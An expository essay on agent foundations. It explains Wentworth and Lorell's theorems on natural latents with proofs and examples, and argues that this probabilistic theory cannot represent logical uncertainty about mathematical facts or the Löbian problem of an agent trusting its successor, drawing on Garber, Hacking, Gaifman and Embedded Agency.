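# Why information-theoretic abstraction theory does not cover logical uncertainty and Löbian self-trust

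## What are the two theories about, and why expect one to help the other?

Agent foundations is the part of AI safety research that studies reasoning and decision-making in general, rather than in a particular machine. Two of its results concern how far one mind can rely on another, and both are relevant to an agent that is about to change itself. The theory of natural latents, which is about concepts, gives conditions under which two minds that make the same predictions about the world must share some of the ideas behind those predictions. The Löbian obstacle, a result about reasoning named after the logician Martin Löb, is that a consistent agent which acts only on proofs cannot prove the general soundness of a successor that uses the same theory.

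### An agent that replaces itself

Suppose a program runs a city's waterworks with the goal of keeping the water safe to drink, and it has written a better version of itself that could take over. The old version represents water by a dozen test results, such as chlorine, lead and bacterial count. The new version has a much finer model of molecules and flows, in which nothing is labeled "safe". Before handing over control, the old version must establish that what the new version pursues as "safe water" is the same thing it was pursuing itself. It must also establish that when the new version concludes that opening a certain valve will do no harm, the conclusion is true.

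Either assurance can hold without the other. A successor could inherit the concept of safe water intact but make a subtle reasoning mistake and choose a valve that poisons the supply. Or it could reason flawlessly about a slightly different concept, such as water that passes the twelve tests.

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the mathematics of abstraction, raised the worry about meaning in a 2019 essay, *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*. He asked whether an agent whose goals refer to an old, less reliable map of the world can safely translate them onto a new one, and whether those goals made sense in the world to begin with. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) raises the worry about reasoning, using the example of a machine deciding whether to rewrite its own source code. The machine has to affirm in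 advance that any judgement the new version might make is correct, not just approve one conclusion it can inspect. Weaver points out that it cannot even affirm that the reasoning it already uses is sound.

If the old program checked each of its successor's conclusions, it would be doing the successor's work again, and a better version is meant to reach conclusions the old one could not reach, or not in time. The same problem arises when an agent builds nothing and merely learns. An agent that studies overnight becomes a somewhat different reasoner, and the plans it made yesterday depend on what this reasoner will do. Abram Demski, a researcher who has worked on the problem for years, asks the general question in *seeking collaborators*, a description of his project: when can one intelligence trust another? The technical term is "tiling". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025)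 defines a property as one that tiles when agents that have it maintain it over time.

### Probability and information

The theory of natural latents uses a few ideas from probability. A *probability distribution* gives each possible outcome a number between zero and one, and the numbers add up to one. For a fair die, each face gets one sixth. A *random variable* is a quantity whose value depends on the outcome, such as the number the die shows or whether that number is even.

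*Entropy* measures how uncertain a distribution leaves an observer. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the standard definition, which goes back to Claude Shannon. For a random variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p_x$,

$$H(X) = \sum_x p_x \log_2 \frac{1}{p_x}.$$

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.58. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, since an observer who guesses heads will seldom be wrong. Entropy is zero exactly when some outcome has probability one, as with a coin that has heads on both sides. Reporting the outcomes in binary takes at least $H(X)$ digits per outcome on average, and the best code takes at most one more.

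Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, not of an individual outcome. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, even if each message is a very long string with no pattern.

*Conditional entropy*, written $H(X \mid Y)$, is the average uncertainty that remains about $X$ for someone who knows $Y$. An observer who hears that the die shows an even number still has three equally likely faces to consider, or about 1.58 bits of uncertainty. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty in the other. The appendix to *What Is a Macrostate*, a paper on statistical physics, defines it as $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$. For the die, it is 2.58 minus 1.58, or exactly 1 bit. Someone who knows the face also knows whether it is even, so the conditional entropy of evenness given the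 face is zero. A conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ of zero means that $X$ is a function of $Y$.

The last notion is *conditional independence*. A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Somebody draws a coin without looking and flips it twice. The chance of heads on the second flip is initially one half, but it rises to 0.82 if the first flip comes up heads, because heads is evidence about which coin was drawn. The two flips share about 0.32 bits of mutual information. Once an observer knows which coin was drawn, the first flip no longer helps predict the second. The flips are then independent *given* the coin, which means their mutual information given the coin is zero.

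The coin in this story is a latent variable, something we posit in a model to explain what an observer sees. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent "natural" when the observations are independent given the latent and each observation alone is enough to determine it. For example, one chunk of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature of the whole.

### Formal proof

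The Löbian obstacle uses different concepts. A *formal theory* consists of axioms in an exact language and rules for deriving further statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires, importantly for machines, that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, which has a handful of axioms about counting, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction.

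A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. If $n'$ means the number after $n$, then 1 is $0'$ and 2 is $0''$. Two axioms of Peano arithmetic are $x + 0 = x$ and $x + y' = (x + y)'$. They give $0' + 0' = (0' + 0)' = 0''$, which is a proof that $1 + 1 = 2$.

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Peano arithmetic proves that 0 is different from 1, so adding the axiom $0 = 1$ would make it inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves every statement. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true. A sound theory is always consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can prove false statements. For example, a theory whose only axiom is "every number is even" is consistent, because it has no other axiom to contradict this one,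 but the axiom is false, since 3 is odd. A guarantee that its successor is consistent is therefore not enough for the waterworks program, which also needs what the successor proves about the valve to be true.

### Embedded agency

Logical uncertainty and trust in successors both belong to a larger subject, the difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it models and acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys these difficulties and introduces them through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what each button press would do. He never has to think about himself. Emmy acts in the real world. She is inside her environment and smaller than it, so she cannot store an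 accurate, detailed model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can improve or damage herself.

Most theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei. The best-known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers can contain AIXI itself. The waterworks program is in Emmy's position because it runs on machines in the city whose water it manages, and its successor will be part of that city too.

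Demski and Garrabrant split the subject into four problems. *Decision theory* concerns how an agent can compare its possible actions when the action it will take is just another fact about the world. *Embedded world-models* concerns how a model can be useful though it is much smaller than what it represents. *Robust delegation* concerns how an agent can hand its goals to something more capable than itself, and *subsystem alignment* concerns how it can avoid having parts that work against the whole. They warn that these problems are not separate.

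Logical uncertainty is part of the problem of embedded world-models. An agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe and still be able to work out very little of what follows from them. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this, because it assumes that a Bayesian reasoner, one that holds beliefs as probabilities and updates them by the standard rule, knows every consequence of its beliefs (logical omniscience). Demski and Garrabrant compare probability to a pair of scales, where possible worlds are the weights and each observation removes some of them, and logic to a tree that grows from its axioms and never finishes growing. An agent has to know what a hypothesis predicts to weigh it against the evidence, and that prediction is often on a branch the agent has not reached. The problem of embedded world-models also includes what they call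 ontological crises, in which an agent finds that its goal refers to things a better model does not contain, as the waterworks program does with the word "safe".

Trust in successors is part of robust delegation. The kind at issue is *Vingean reflection*, which means relying on a future self to apply its intelligence to one's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. For example, a driver going to a new city plans the route and leaves the individual steps to their future self.

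Logical uncertainty and self-trust are connected. Demski and Garrabrant observe that for a logically omniscient agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally means knowing one particular policy, which it can predict in advance. Such an agent would not need trust, because it could look at everything its successor was going to do and decide whether it approved. The waterworks program needs trust because it cannot work out what follows from its successor's code, even when it can read the code. A theory that offers nothing on logical uncertainty will therefore probably struggle with self-trust too, but a good account of logical uncertainty could still leave the problem of trust unsolved.

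The hope that a theory of concepts might help with these problems goes back to Wentworth's 2019 essay *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, which proposed that the problems of embedded agency mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. He described abstraction as throwing away information about a system while keeping enough to predict some aspects of it reliably, as a street map does. The idea is attractive because Emmy's model has to be smaller than her world, so it must leave things out, and what it can safely leave out is a question about abstraction. Wentworth thought that self-improvement was much the same problem "on hard mode", although he allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that makes its own code run faster without changing what the code does. He presented the claim as an intuition and did not try to prove it. Six years later, his work with Lorell supplied theorems about when two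 agents must share a concept, so one can now ask whether the mathematics covers all the problems in his proposal.

### Three meanings of "no handle"

The complaint that abstraction theory does not help with logical uncertainty or self-trust could mean any of three things, each requiring quite different evidence.

The mildest complaint about a theory is that its definitions cannot express the question, so it gives no answer, right or wrong. Genetics doesn't cover chess openings, and nobody considers this a flaw. Checking what the definitions can express is enough to establish this complaint.

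A more serious charge is error, where a question can be stated in the theory's own terms but the resulting answer is false. A digit of pi that nobody has computed might be an example. It has only one possible value, so a distribution that respects the laws of arithmetic gives it an entropy of zero, as if everyone already knew it. One clear example would be enough to establish error, but people can dispute what counts as one. A defender could reply that entropy was never meant to measure that kind of ignorance, which would leave only the weaker charge that the theory doesn't address the question.

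The strongest complaint is that no extension of abstraction theory could cover logical uncertainty and Löbian self-trust. A single working extension would refute this claim, but only a theorem could establish it, and proving one requires agreement on what counts as an extension. If an extension may discard probability distributions and keep only the word "abstraction", almost anything qualifies and the claim is hopeless. The claim may be true, but is hardly interesting, if every definition has to stay unchanged.

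Wentworth has granted part of the complaint. In a 2022 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that his framework relied on probabilistic conditional independence and was very bad at mathematical abstractions such as groups and fields, two of the basic structures of algebra. It "does not handle that at all", he said. He still expected it to generalise once somebody had the right language, which he thought would probably be category theory, a very general mathematics of structures and the maps between them. His remarks were about the concepts mathematicians use. They did not address logical uncertainty, the ignorance of a reasoner who has yet to finish a calculation, still less self-trust, the question of whether to believe that reasoner's conclusions. The framework could easily fare differently on each of these three problems, and a repair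 for logical uncertainty might do nothing for self-trust.

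## What do the theorems on natural latents prove, and what do they assume?

Two people can make the same predictions about everything they observe and still have different ideas of what lies behind it, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. People still share most of their everyday concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so it must have narrowed down the possible meanings before it heard the word. Their theorems describe a kind of concept that any agent with the same predictions must have in some form.

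### Two agents and two observables

Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents who each have a model of two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as sensor readings from two districts of a city's water network. Each model also contains a latent, $\Lambda_A$ for Alice and $\Lambda_B$ for Bob. Alice might explain the readings by the state of the reservoir, and Bob by a long list of chemical concentrations.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob divide their observations into $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the same way and agree on the probability of every pair of values. They also assume that each agent's latent accounts for all the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice and Bob may disagree about anything else, including other things they observe.

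When can Alice be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses? If it is, the value of his latent determines the value of hers. An agent about to hand over to a successor would want this guarantee because it covers successors whose internal concepts the agent has never seen.

### Mediation and redundancy

*Mediation* is Wentworth and Lorell's name for the independence of the observables given the latent:

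$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

One observable then provides no further information about the other once the latent is known, so their mutual information given the latent, $I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda)$, is zero. In the approximate version, it is at most a small number ε of bits.

*Redundancy* is their name for the requirement that each observable alone determine the latent. There must be functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

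$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

with probability one. In terms of entropy, $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$ are both zero, and in the approximate version both are at most ε. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the color of a bicycle in a photograph, which almost any small patch of the frame will reveal. They call a latent that satisfies mediation a "mediator" and one that satisfies redundancy a "redund".

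Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A full record of both observables is a mediator, because it leaves nothing more to learn about either one, but it includes every detail that belongs to only one of them. A constant is a redund, because anyone can state its value without looking at the observables, but it explains nothing. A natural latent has to satisfy both conditions, so it contains "all and only" the information that the observables share, in the words of *A visual guide to natural latents*. The guide's example is a field of red tulips under a meter tall and yellow sunflowers over a meter and a half. Color predicts height across the whole field but not within either species, so species is a mediator. It is also a redund, because either color or height is enough to identify the species.

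Any one chunk of a gas reveals the gas's temperature, and the temperature is also very nearly a mediator. The molecules move chaotically, so the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are almost independent once the temperature is fixed.

Whether a natural latent exists can depend on how one divides the observations. A single roll of a die reveals very little about its bias, so the bias is far from redundant over single rolls. If the observables are two batches of 500 rolls, each batch gives nearly the same estimate of the bias.

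### Why a mediator determines a redund

The central theorem is that if $\Lambda$ is a mediator between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $\Lambda'$ is a redund over them, then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. The proof for two observables is short. Suppose $\Lambda$ takes some particular value $\lambda$ that has positive probability. Given that value, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so any function of $X_1$ is also independent of any function of $X_2$. In particular, $f_1(X_1)$ is independent of $f_2(X_2)$. But both of these are $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself. For any value $a$ it might take,

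$$P(\Lambda' = a \mid \lambda) = P(f_1(X_1) = a \mid \lambda)\,P(f_2(X_2) = a \mid \lambda) = P(\Lambda' = a \mid \lambda)^2.$$

Only zero and one equal their own squares, so every value of $\Lambda'$ has probability zero or one given $\lambda$. Since these probabilities add up to one, exactly one value has probability one. This holds for every possible $\lambda$, so $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = 0$.

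Real observations are noisy, so the theorem would be of little use if it failed as soon as the conditions held only approximately. It degrades gradually instead:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

The uncertainty that remains about the redund, for someone who knows the mediator, is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. To derive this, split the uncertainty into the part that $X_1$ would remove and the part that it would leave:

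$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = I(\Lambda';X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda, X_1).$$

The last term is at most $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$, because extra knowledge never increases entropy on average. To bound the other term, note that $X_1$ carries at least as much information about the pair $(\Lambda', X_2)$ as about $\Lambda'$ alone. The chain rule for mutual information then divides the information about the pair into two parts, what $X_1$ reveals about $X_2$ and what it adds about $\Lambda'$ for someone who already knows $X_2$:

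$$I(\Lambda';X_1 \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_2;X_1 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda';X_1 \mid \Lambda, X_2).$$

The information gained about $\Lambda'$ cannot exceed the uncertainty that remained about it, so the final term is at most $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$. Adding the pieces gives the bound, which reduces to the exact theorem if all three errors are zero.

For discrete variables, a small conditional entropy implies that some function of one variable gives the other with high probability. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier essay on the same definitions, leaves open whether this implication holds. By a standard inequality, the chance that the best guess is wrong is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. If $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$ is 0.1 bits, someone who knows $\Lambda$ can guess $\Lambda'$ correctly at least 95% of the time.

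A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies to it in both roles. Because it is a redund, it is a function of every mediator, which makes it the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observables. It also determines every redund, because it is a mediator, so it is the largest variable that can be determined from each observable alone. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other, which makes them the same variable up to a relabeling of values.

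### When Alice can be sure

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

Suppose first that it is. Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption and Alice's is a redund, so by the theorem hers is a function of his. The theorem concerns variables in a single probability distribution, and Alice and Bob have separate models, but they agree about the observables. Alice's latent is a function of $X_1$, so Bob can add that function to his own model, where $X_1$ has the same probabilities as in hers. In the approximate case, one can draw the observables from the distribution they share and then draw each latent from its owner's model. The error bound is the same however the two latents are related, because the mediation error depends only on Bob's model and the redundancy errors only on Alice's.

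For the other direction, suppose Alice's latent is a mediator and is a function of any latent Bob could choose. Bob could choose $X_1$, which is a mediator because someone who already knows $X_1$ learns nothing more about $X_2$ by hearing $X_1$ again. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also choose $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$. Being a function of each variable is the redundancy condition, so her latent is natural.

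A Bob who uses $X_1$ as his latent is odd because he explains the water in the second district by memorizing the readings from the first. If Alice could rule out such agents, she might get her guarantee from a latent that is not natural, which is why Wentworth and Lorell call their conditions the most general ones only "absent further constraints". The result that natural latents translate holds whether or not such agents are ruled out. Condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, extends this result with an agreement theorem for models with many latents at once, and *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* derives the agreement of natural latents as a special case.

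### How often natural latents exist

The theorems do not guarantee that Alice has a natural latent to use. An exact one exists if and only if the observables satisfy a deterministic constraint, $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ with probability one, and are independent given the value that $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ share. That shared value is then a natural latent.

The visual guide illustrates this with a ten-by-ten table that has a row for each value of one variable and a column for each value of the other. Suppose the probability is spread evenly over two blocks, one where both values are five or less and one where both are more than five. Either value alone determines the block, and within a block the two values are independent. The identity of the block is therefore a natural latent, containing exactly 1 bit of information.

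Information theorists studied this situation decades before the term "natural latent" existed. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) describes the classical construction, a graph in which an edge joins a value of $X_1$ to a value of $X_2$ whenever the two can occur together. The *common part* of the two variables is the label of the connected component that contains their values. Its entropy is at most the mutual information of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the two are equal exactly when the variables are independent given the common part. In that case the common part is an exact natural latent.

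This condition is fragile. In *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, $X_1$ is a fair coin flip and $X_2$ is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a fresh flip replaces the copy. Without this noise, the observables have a common part of 1 bit. The noise makes every combination of values possible, so the table no longer has separate blocks and the common part drops to zero, although the mutual information only falls to 0.955 bits.

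Noise also makes an exact mediator carry more information than the variables share. If $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$ with a 10% chance of being wrong, the two share 0.531 bits, but the simplest exact mediator carries 0.873 bits of information about them. An exact natural latent requires all these quantities to be equal, so in practice the theory is almost entirely about approximate ones.

### Two batches of coin flips

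Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin that may be biased, and she considers every bias between zero and one equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are the observables. The coin's bias is an exact mediator because the batches are independent given the bias. The majority result from the first batch is an approximate redund because the first batch determines it completely and the second batch will usually have the same majority.

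After seeing the second batch, Carol has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the first batch's majority. A rough calculation explains this low figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so she will have real doubts only if the bias is that close to one half. The chance of this is about 6%, and in those cases her uncertainty is roughly 1 bit.

The general theorem allows for two redundancy errors of this size, so it guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the reader to improve this to 0.058 bits. The inequality derived above gives the 0.058 bound because one of the two redundancy errors is zero. The true value, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is quite tight here.

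The example illustrates the theorem with two latents, neither of which is a good natural latent. The majority is a poor mediator. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and knowing only that heads won does not explain this. The exact bias mediates well, but it contains more detail than a single batch can reveal. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates how much a second batch adds to what the first reveals about the bias. Doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information however long the batches are.

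Each batch nearly determines the bias only after rounding. Coarser rounding makes the two batches more likely to give the same value, but it leaves more of the dependence between them unexplained. The same must hold for the temperature of a gas, which two chunks can both determine to the nearest degree but not to the last decimal place.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* works out this trade-off in full for two measurements that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$ between zero and one. A latent that accounts for all of the correlation has a redundancy error of at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\rho)$ bits for at least one of the measurements. This bound approaches half a bit as the measurements become nearly identical. In that limit, an agent that cares equally about both kinds of error can reduce each to about a fifth of a bit at best. These bounds apply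 to quantities that vary smoothly. The errors can be much smaller for categories with a clear gap between them, such as the tulips and sunflowers.

In their earlier work, Wentworth and Lorell used a looser definition of a natural latent, which lets the latent contain random noise as long as neither observable gives any information about the latent that the other does not. These "stochastic" latents are easier to find in data, but their guarantee of translation had what Wentworth and Lorell called an "ugly and confusing caveat". In 2025 they announced a proof that an approximate stochastic natural latent always implies an approximate deterministic one, but withdrew it after Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw.

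Lorell returned to the problem with the help of language models. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) presents a new proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one with at most 1,771 times the total error. Contributors have since reduced the factor to 96 and found that it cannot be lower than about 1.95. With a factor of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic one with an error below 0.1 bits, which is useful. If the stochastic latent's error is 0.05 bits, the bound rises to 4.8 bits, which guarantees almost nothing.

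### What the theorems assume

Every step in these proofs relies on the laws of probability, so each agent needs a single coherent distribution over its observables and latents. Wentworth and Lorell take that distribution as given, without asking how the agent arrived at it or whether the agent could calculate its probabilities. An agent whose probabilities are still incoherent because it is partway through a calculation does not meet the theorems' conditions.

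Requiring two agents to agree about the observables is a strong assumption. A successor should predict some things better than the agent it replaces, so the two will disagree about those things. The guarantee covers only the parts of the world that the old agent already predicted as the new one does. Even near-perfect agreement is not always enough. Suppose Bob allows a one-in-a-million chance that both observables will contain the same random string of a billion bits, and Alice rules this out. They will almost never be surprised by different things, but the possibility adds about 1,000 bits to the average information that the observables share in Bob's model, and Alice's latent contains none of those bits.

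Here, as elsewhere in mathematics, a function is any rule that assigns one output to each input, whether or not anyone can carry it out. Suppose both observables contain the same very large number, the product of two secret primes, along with some unrelated noise. Bob uses the product as his latent, and Alice uses the pair of primes. Both latents are natural, because each observable determines the product and the product determines the primes. By the theorem, Alice and Bob have the same concept, and $H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B)$ is zero.

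Suppose Alice's latent is a pair of primes, each hundreds of digits long, and Bob's is their product. Alice can translate her latent into Bob's with one multiplication. Bob has to factor the product to translate his into hers, which takes vastly longer by any publicly known method. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible "in principle", and they acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. A version of the theorem for agents with limited computing power would need a narrower definition of a function.

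Finally, the conditions depend only on probabilities, not on what a variable is about. The visual guide shuffles the rows and columns of a table until the blocks are no longer visible, and the natural latent does not change. A variable that records whether a coin landed heads would be interchangeable with one that records whether a successor's reasoning is sound if their probabilities matched.

The conditions also don't require the shared probabilities to be accurate. The theorems apply even if the waterworks program and its successor are both confident that a contaminated supply is clean.

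## Why does a mathematical fact carry no information in this theory?

The agents in the theorems on natural latents can be badly wrong about the water supply, but the rules of probability require them to be right about arithmetic. A small example shows how this requirement affects the theory.

Two machines in different cities each calculate and print the millionth decimal digit of pi. The first uses John Machin's formula from 1706, and the second uses a much faster one published by David and Gregory Chudnovsky in the 1980s. The printed digits are the observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Someone who has seen neither printout and has not done the calculation would probably give each possible digit a one in ten chance. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes the same reaction to the $10^{100}$th digit and points out that nothing about that digit is random.

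### Why coherent beliefs include every theorem

Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a short argument for why. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The axioms of arithmetic imply that the millionth digit of pi is a 1, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that obeys the rules of probability must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

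Any value for the digit other than 1 contradicts the axioms, and a contradiction implies every statement. So a reasoner who is certain of the axioms, but gives the digit a 10% chance of being a 1 and a 90% chance of being something else, must also give at least a 90% chance to 0 = 1.

The usual defense of these rules is an argument about bets. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), calls a person's degrees of belief *coherent* if no series of bets at the corresponding odds would lose money in every possible state of the world. A person who gives each digit a one-in-ten chance will sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 1. The digit is a 1 in every possible state, so the seller is certain to lose ninety cents, and the only safe price for the ticket is a dollar.

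A *model* of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all the theory's axioms hold. Yuan states the general result, which he credits to the logician Haim Gaifman: if a coherent reasoner is certain of the axioms, the probability it assigns to a statement is always the chance that the statement holds in a randomly drawn model. Provable statements hold in every model, so they have probability one. The reasoner can still be uncertain about statements that the axioms leave open, but not about a digit of pi, because calculating the digit proves what it is.

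### Two printouts with nothing to share

A logically omniscient reasoner assigns probability one to both printouts showing a 1. Each printout therefore has zero entropy, as does anything calculated from them, and their mutual information is zero. The only natural latent is a constant, because redundancy makes any natural latent a function of $X_1$, which never varies.

The translation theorem still holds for mathematical facts, but only trivially. If Alice's latent is the millionth digit of pi, it is a function of whatever latent Bob uses, because the rule "always answer 1" counts as a function. The number of primes below a billion and the output of a given program on a given input are also constants, so the theory treats them all as the same variable up to a relabeling. Program outputs matter most for the waterworks program, because whether its successor's code would open a valve in response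 to a particular set of sensor readings is a mathematical fact of this kind.

The mutual information between the printouts is still zero if the hardware is unreliable. Suppose each machine independently prints a wrong digit 1% of the time, with all nine wrong digits equally likely. Each printout then has 0.11 bits of entropy, all of it from uncertainty about faults, and a fault in one city is no evidence of a fault in the other.

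The theory can handle a digit whose position is chosen at random. Suppose a person secretly picks a random position between one and a million, and both machines print the digit at that position. Each of the ten digits fills between 9.95% and 10.04% of the first million places, so even a logically omniscient observer has about 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the printouts, and the digit is a natural latent. But this uncertainty is about the person's choice, so the entropy drops to zero once the observer learns the position.

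### Attempts to make room for ignorance

L. J. Savage, a founder of the theory of personal probability, raised the problem in 1967 with the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. That person can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking's paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, from the same year, begins with this complaint. Hacking weakened the standard of coherence so that a state of the world counts as possible for a person who does not yet know that logic excludes it. Under this standard, the person selling ten-cent tickets is ignorant rather than irrational.

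Garber objected to the way the standard theory separates two kinds of ignorance. Nobody thinks it irrational not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds, but a coherent reasoner has to know the smallest prime above one million. (It is 1,000,003.) He also argued that the problem affects empirical science. By 1915, astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory did not explain. Einstein became more confident in general relativity when he found that it accounted for the shift. Bayes' rule gives

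$$P(T \mid e) = P(T)\,\frac{P(e \mid T)}{P(e)},$$

where $T$ is the theory and $e$ the evidence. If $e$ is already certain, then $P(e)$ and $P(e \mid T)$ are both one, and the probability of the theory does not move. Garber's diagnosis was that Einstein had learned something else, namely that his theory entailed the evidence. An omniscient reasoner would have known this as soon as it considered the theory.

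This matters for natural latents too. Wentworth and Lorell require Alice and Bob to agree about the observables, which means their models must imply the same predictions about them. Working out what a model implies can take a calculation as hard as Einstein's.

Garber's remedy was to replace the single language for all of science with a small one for each problem. In the small language, "$T$ entails $e$" is one unanalyzed sentence. The possible states of the world are all the ways of marking the sentences true or false, so a bet against the entailment no longer loses in every state. Garber added one rule to make the sentence behave like an entailment: if $A$ and "$A$ entails $B$" are both true, then $B$ must be true. He proved that coherent probabilities can obey this rule while giving every such sentence a value strictly between zero and one, except those in which a tautology entails a contradiction.

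The philosopher David Corfield, commenting on Yuan's essay, gives an example of how learning would work on this approach. A student is 50% sure of a formula for the curved surface area of a truncated cone, and sees a 10% chance that the formula is wrong but still gives the right area for a flat ring, the special case of zero height. A friend reports that the formula does give the right area for the ring. The student's confidence should rise to $0.5/(0.5+0.1)$, or about 83%, although the student knew the area of a ring all along.

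In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson argues that approaches like Garber's have serious internal difficulties and cannot solve the problem of old evidence, which he thinks has a straightforward classical solution. That dispute is about how evidence confirms theories. The part of Garber's work that is useful for natural latents is the theorem that the probabilities exist, which holds whether or not they explain Einstein's reasoning.

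In 2004, Gaifman proposed a way to assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic for a reasoner with limited powers of deduction. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, treat Savage's challenge as the question of how someone can learn from mere thinking or computing. They propose measuring incoherence and using the measurement as a guide. The person selling tickets for ten cents has a sure loss of ninety cents on each. If a partial calculation showed that the digit was odd, the price would rise to twenty cents and the sure loss would fall to eighty. This is an attractive way to measure a reasoner's progress, but the theorems on natural latents are about coherent probabilities, and someone would have to prove them again for incoherent ones.

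### Treating the digit as random

The obvious repair is to treat the digit as uniformly distributed over 0 to 9 and assume that the machines always agree. Each printout then has $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32, bits of entropy, all of it shared with the other. The digit is an exact natural latent, because either printout determines it and the printouts are independent given the digit. If each machine makes errors 1% of the time, the digit is still an approximate natural latent, with a redundancy error of 0.11 bits. One would like the theory to treat the example this way, because the value of pi explains why two machines that have never communicated print the same thing.

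Taken alone, the ten probabilities obey every rule, so the proofs about natural latents apply to them. They conflict with certainty about the axioms of arithmetic, because those axioms imply that the digit is 1, so the digit 1 must get probability one. Garber's method avoids this conflict by using a language with ten sentences about the digit and none about how to calculate it. But if the language also includes each step of the calculation, and the reasoner is certain of the first step and certain that each step leads to the next, coherence makes it certain of the last step, which is the digit. The method therefore works only if the language leaves out the calculation, but a reasoner has to represent the calculation to perform it.

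The source of the uniform distribution is also unclear. Wentworth and Lorell take the distribution as given, which is reasonable for a gas because physics and past measurements supply one. For a digit of pi, the argument for giving each value a probability of one in ten is an analogy with pi's other digits, and Yuan notes that when he wrote, nobody had proved that the digits occur equally often in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly criticize proposals like Hacking's, which relax the rules until the reasoner finds a proof, for leaving open what the probabilities should be before then.

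The assumption that the machines agree needs a source as well. Machin's formula looks nothing like the Chudnovsky brothers' formula, and it takes a theorem to show that they give the same number. A reasoner who has never thought about the connection might treat the two outputs as unrelated. How much the printouts share therefore depends on how much mathematics the reasoner has done:

| What the reasoner has worked out | Entropy of each printout | Mutual information | Natural latent |
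|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the digit nor that the formulas agree | 3.32 bits | 0 bits | A constant |
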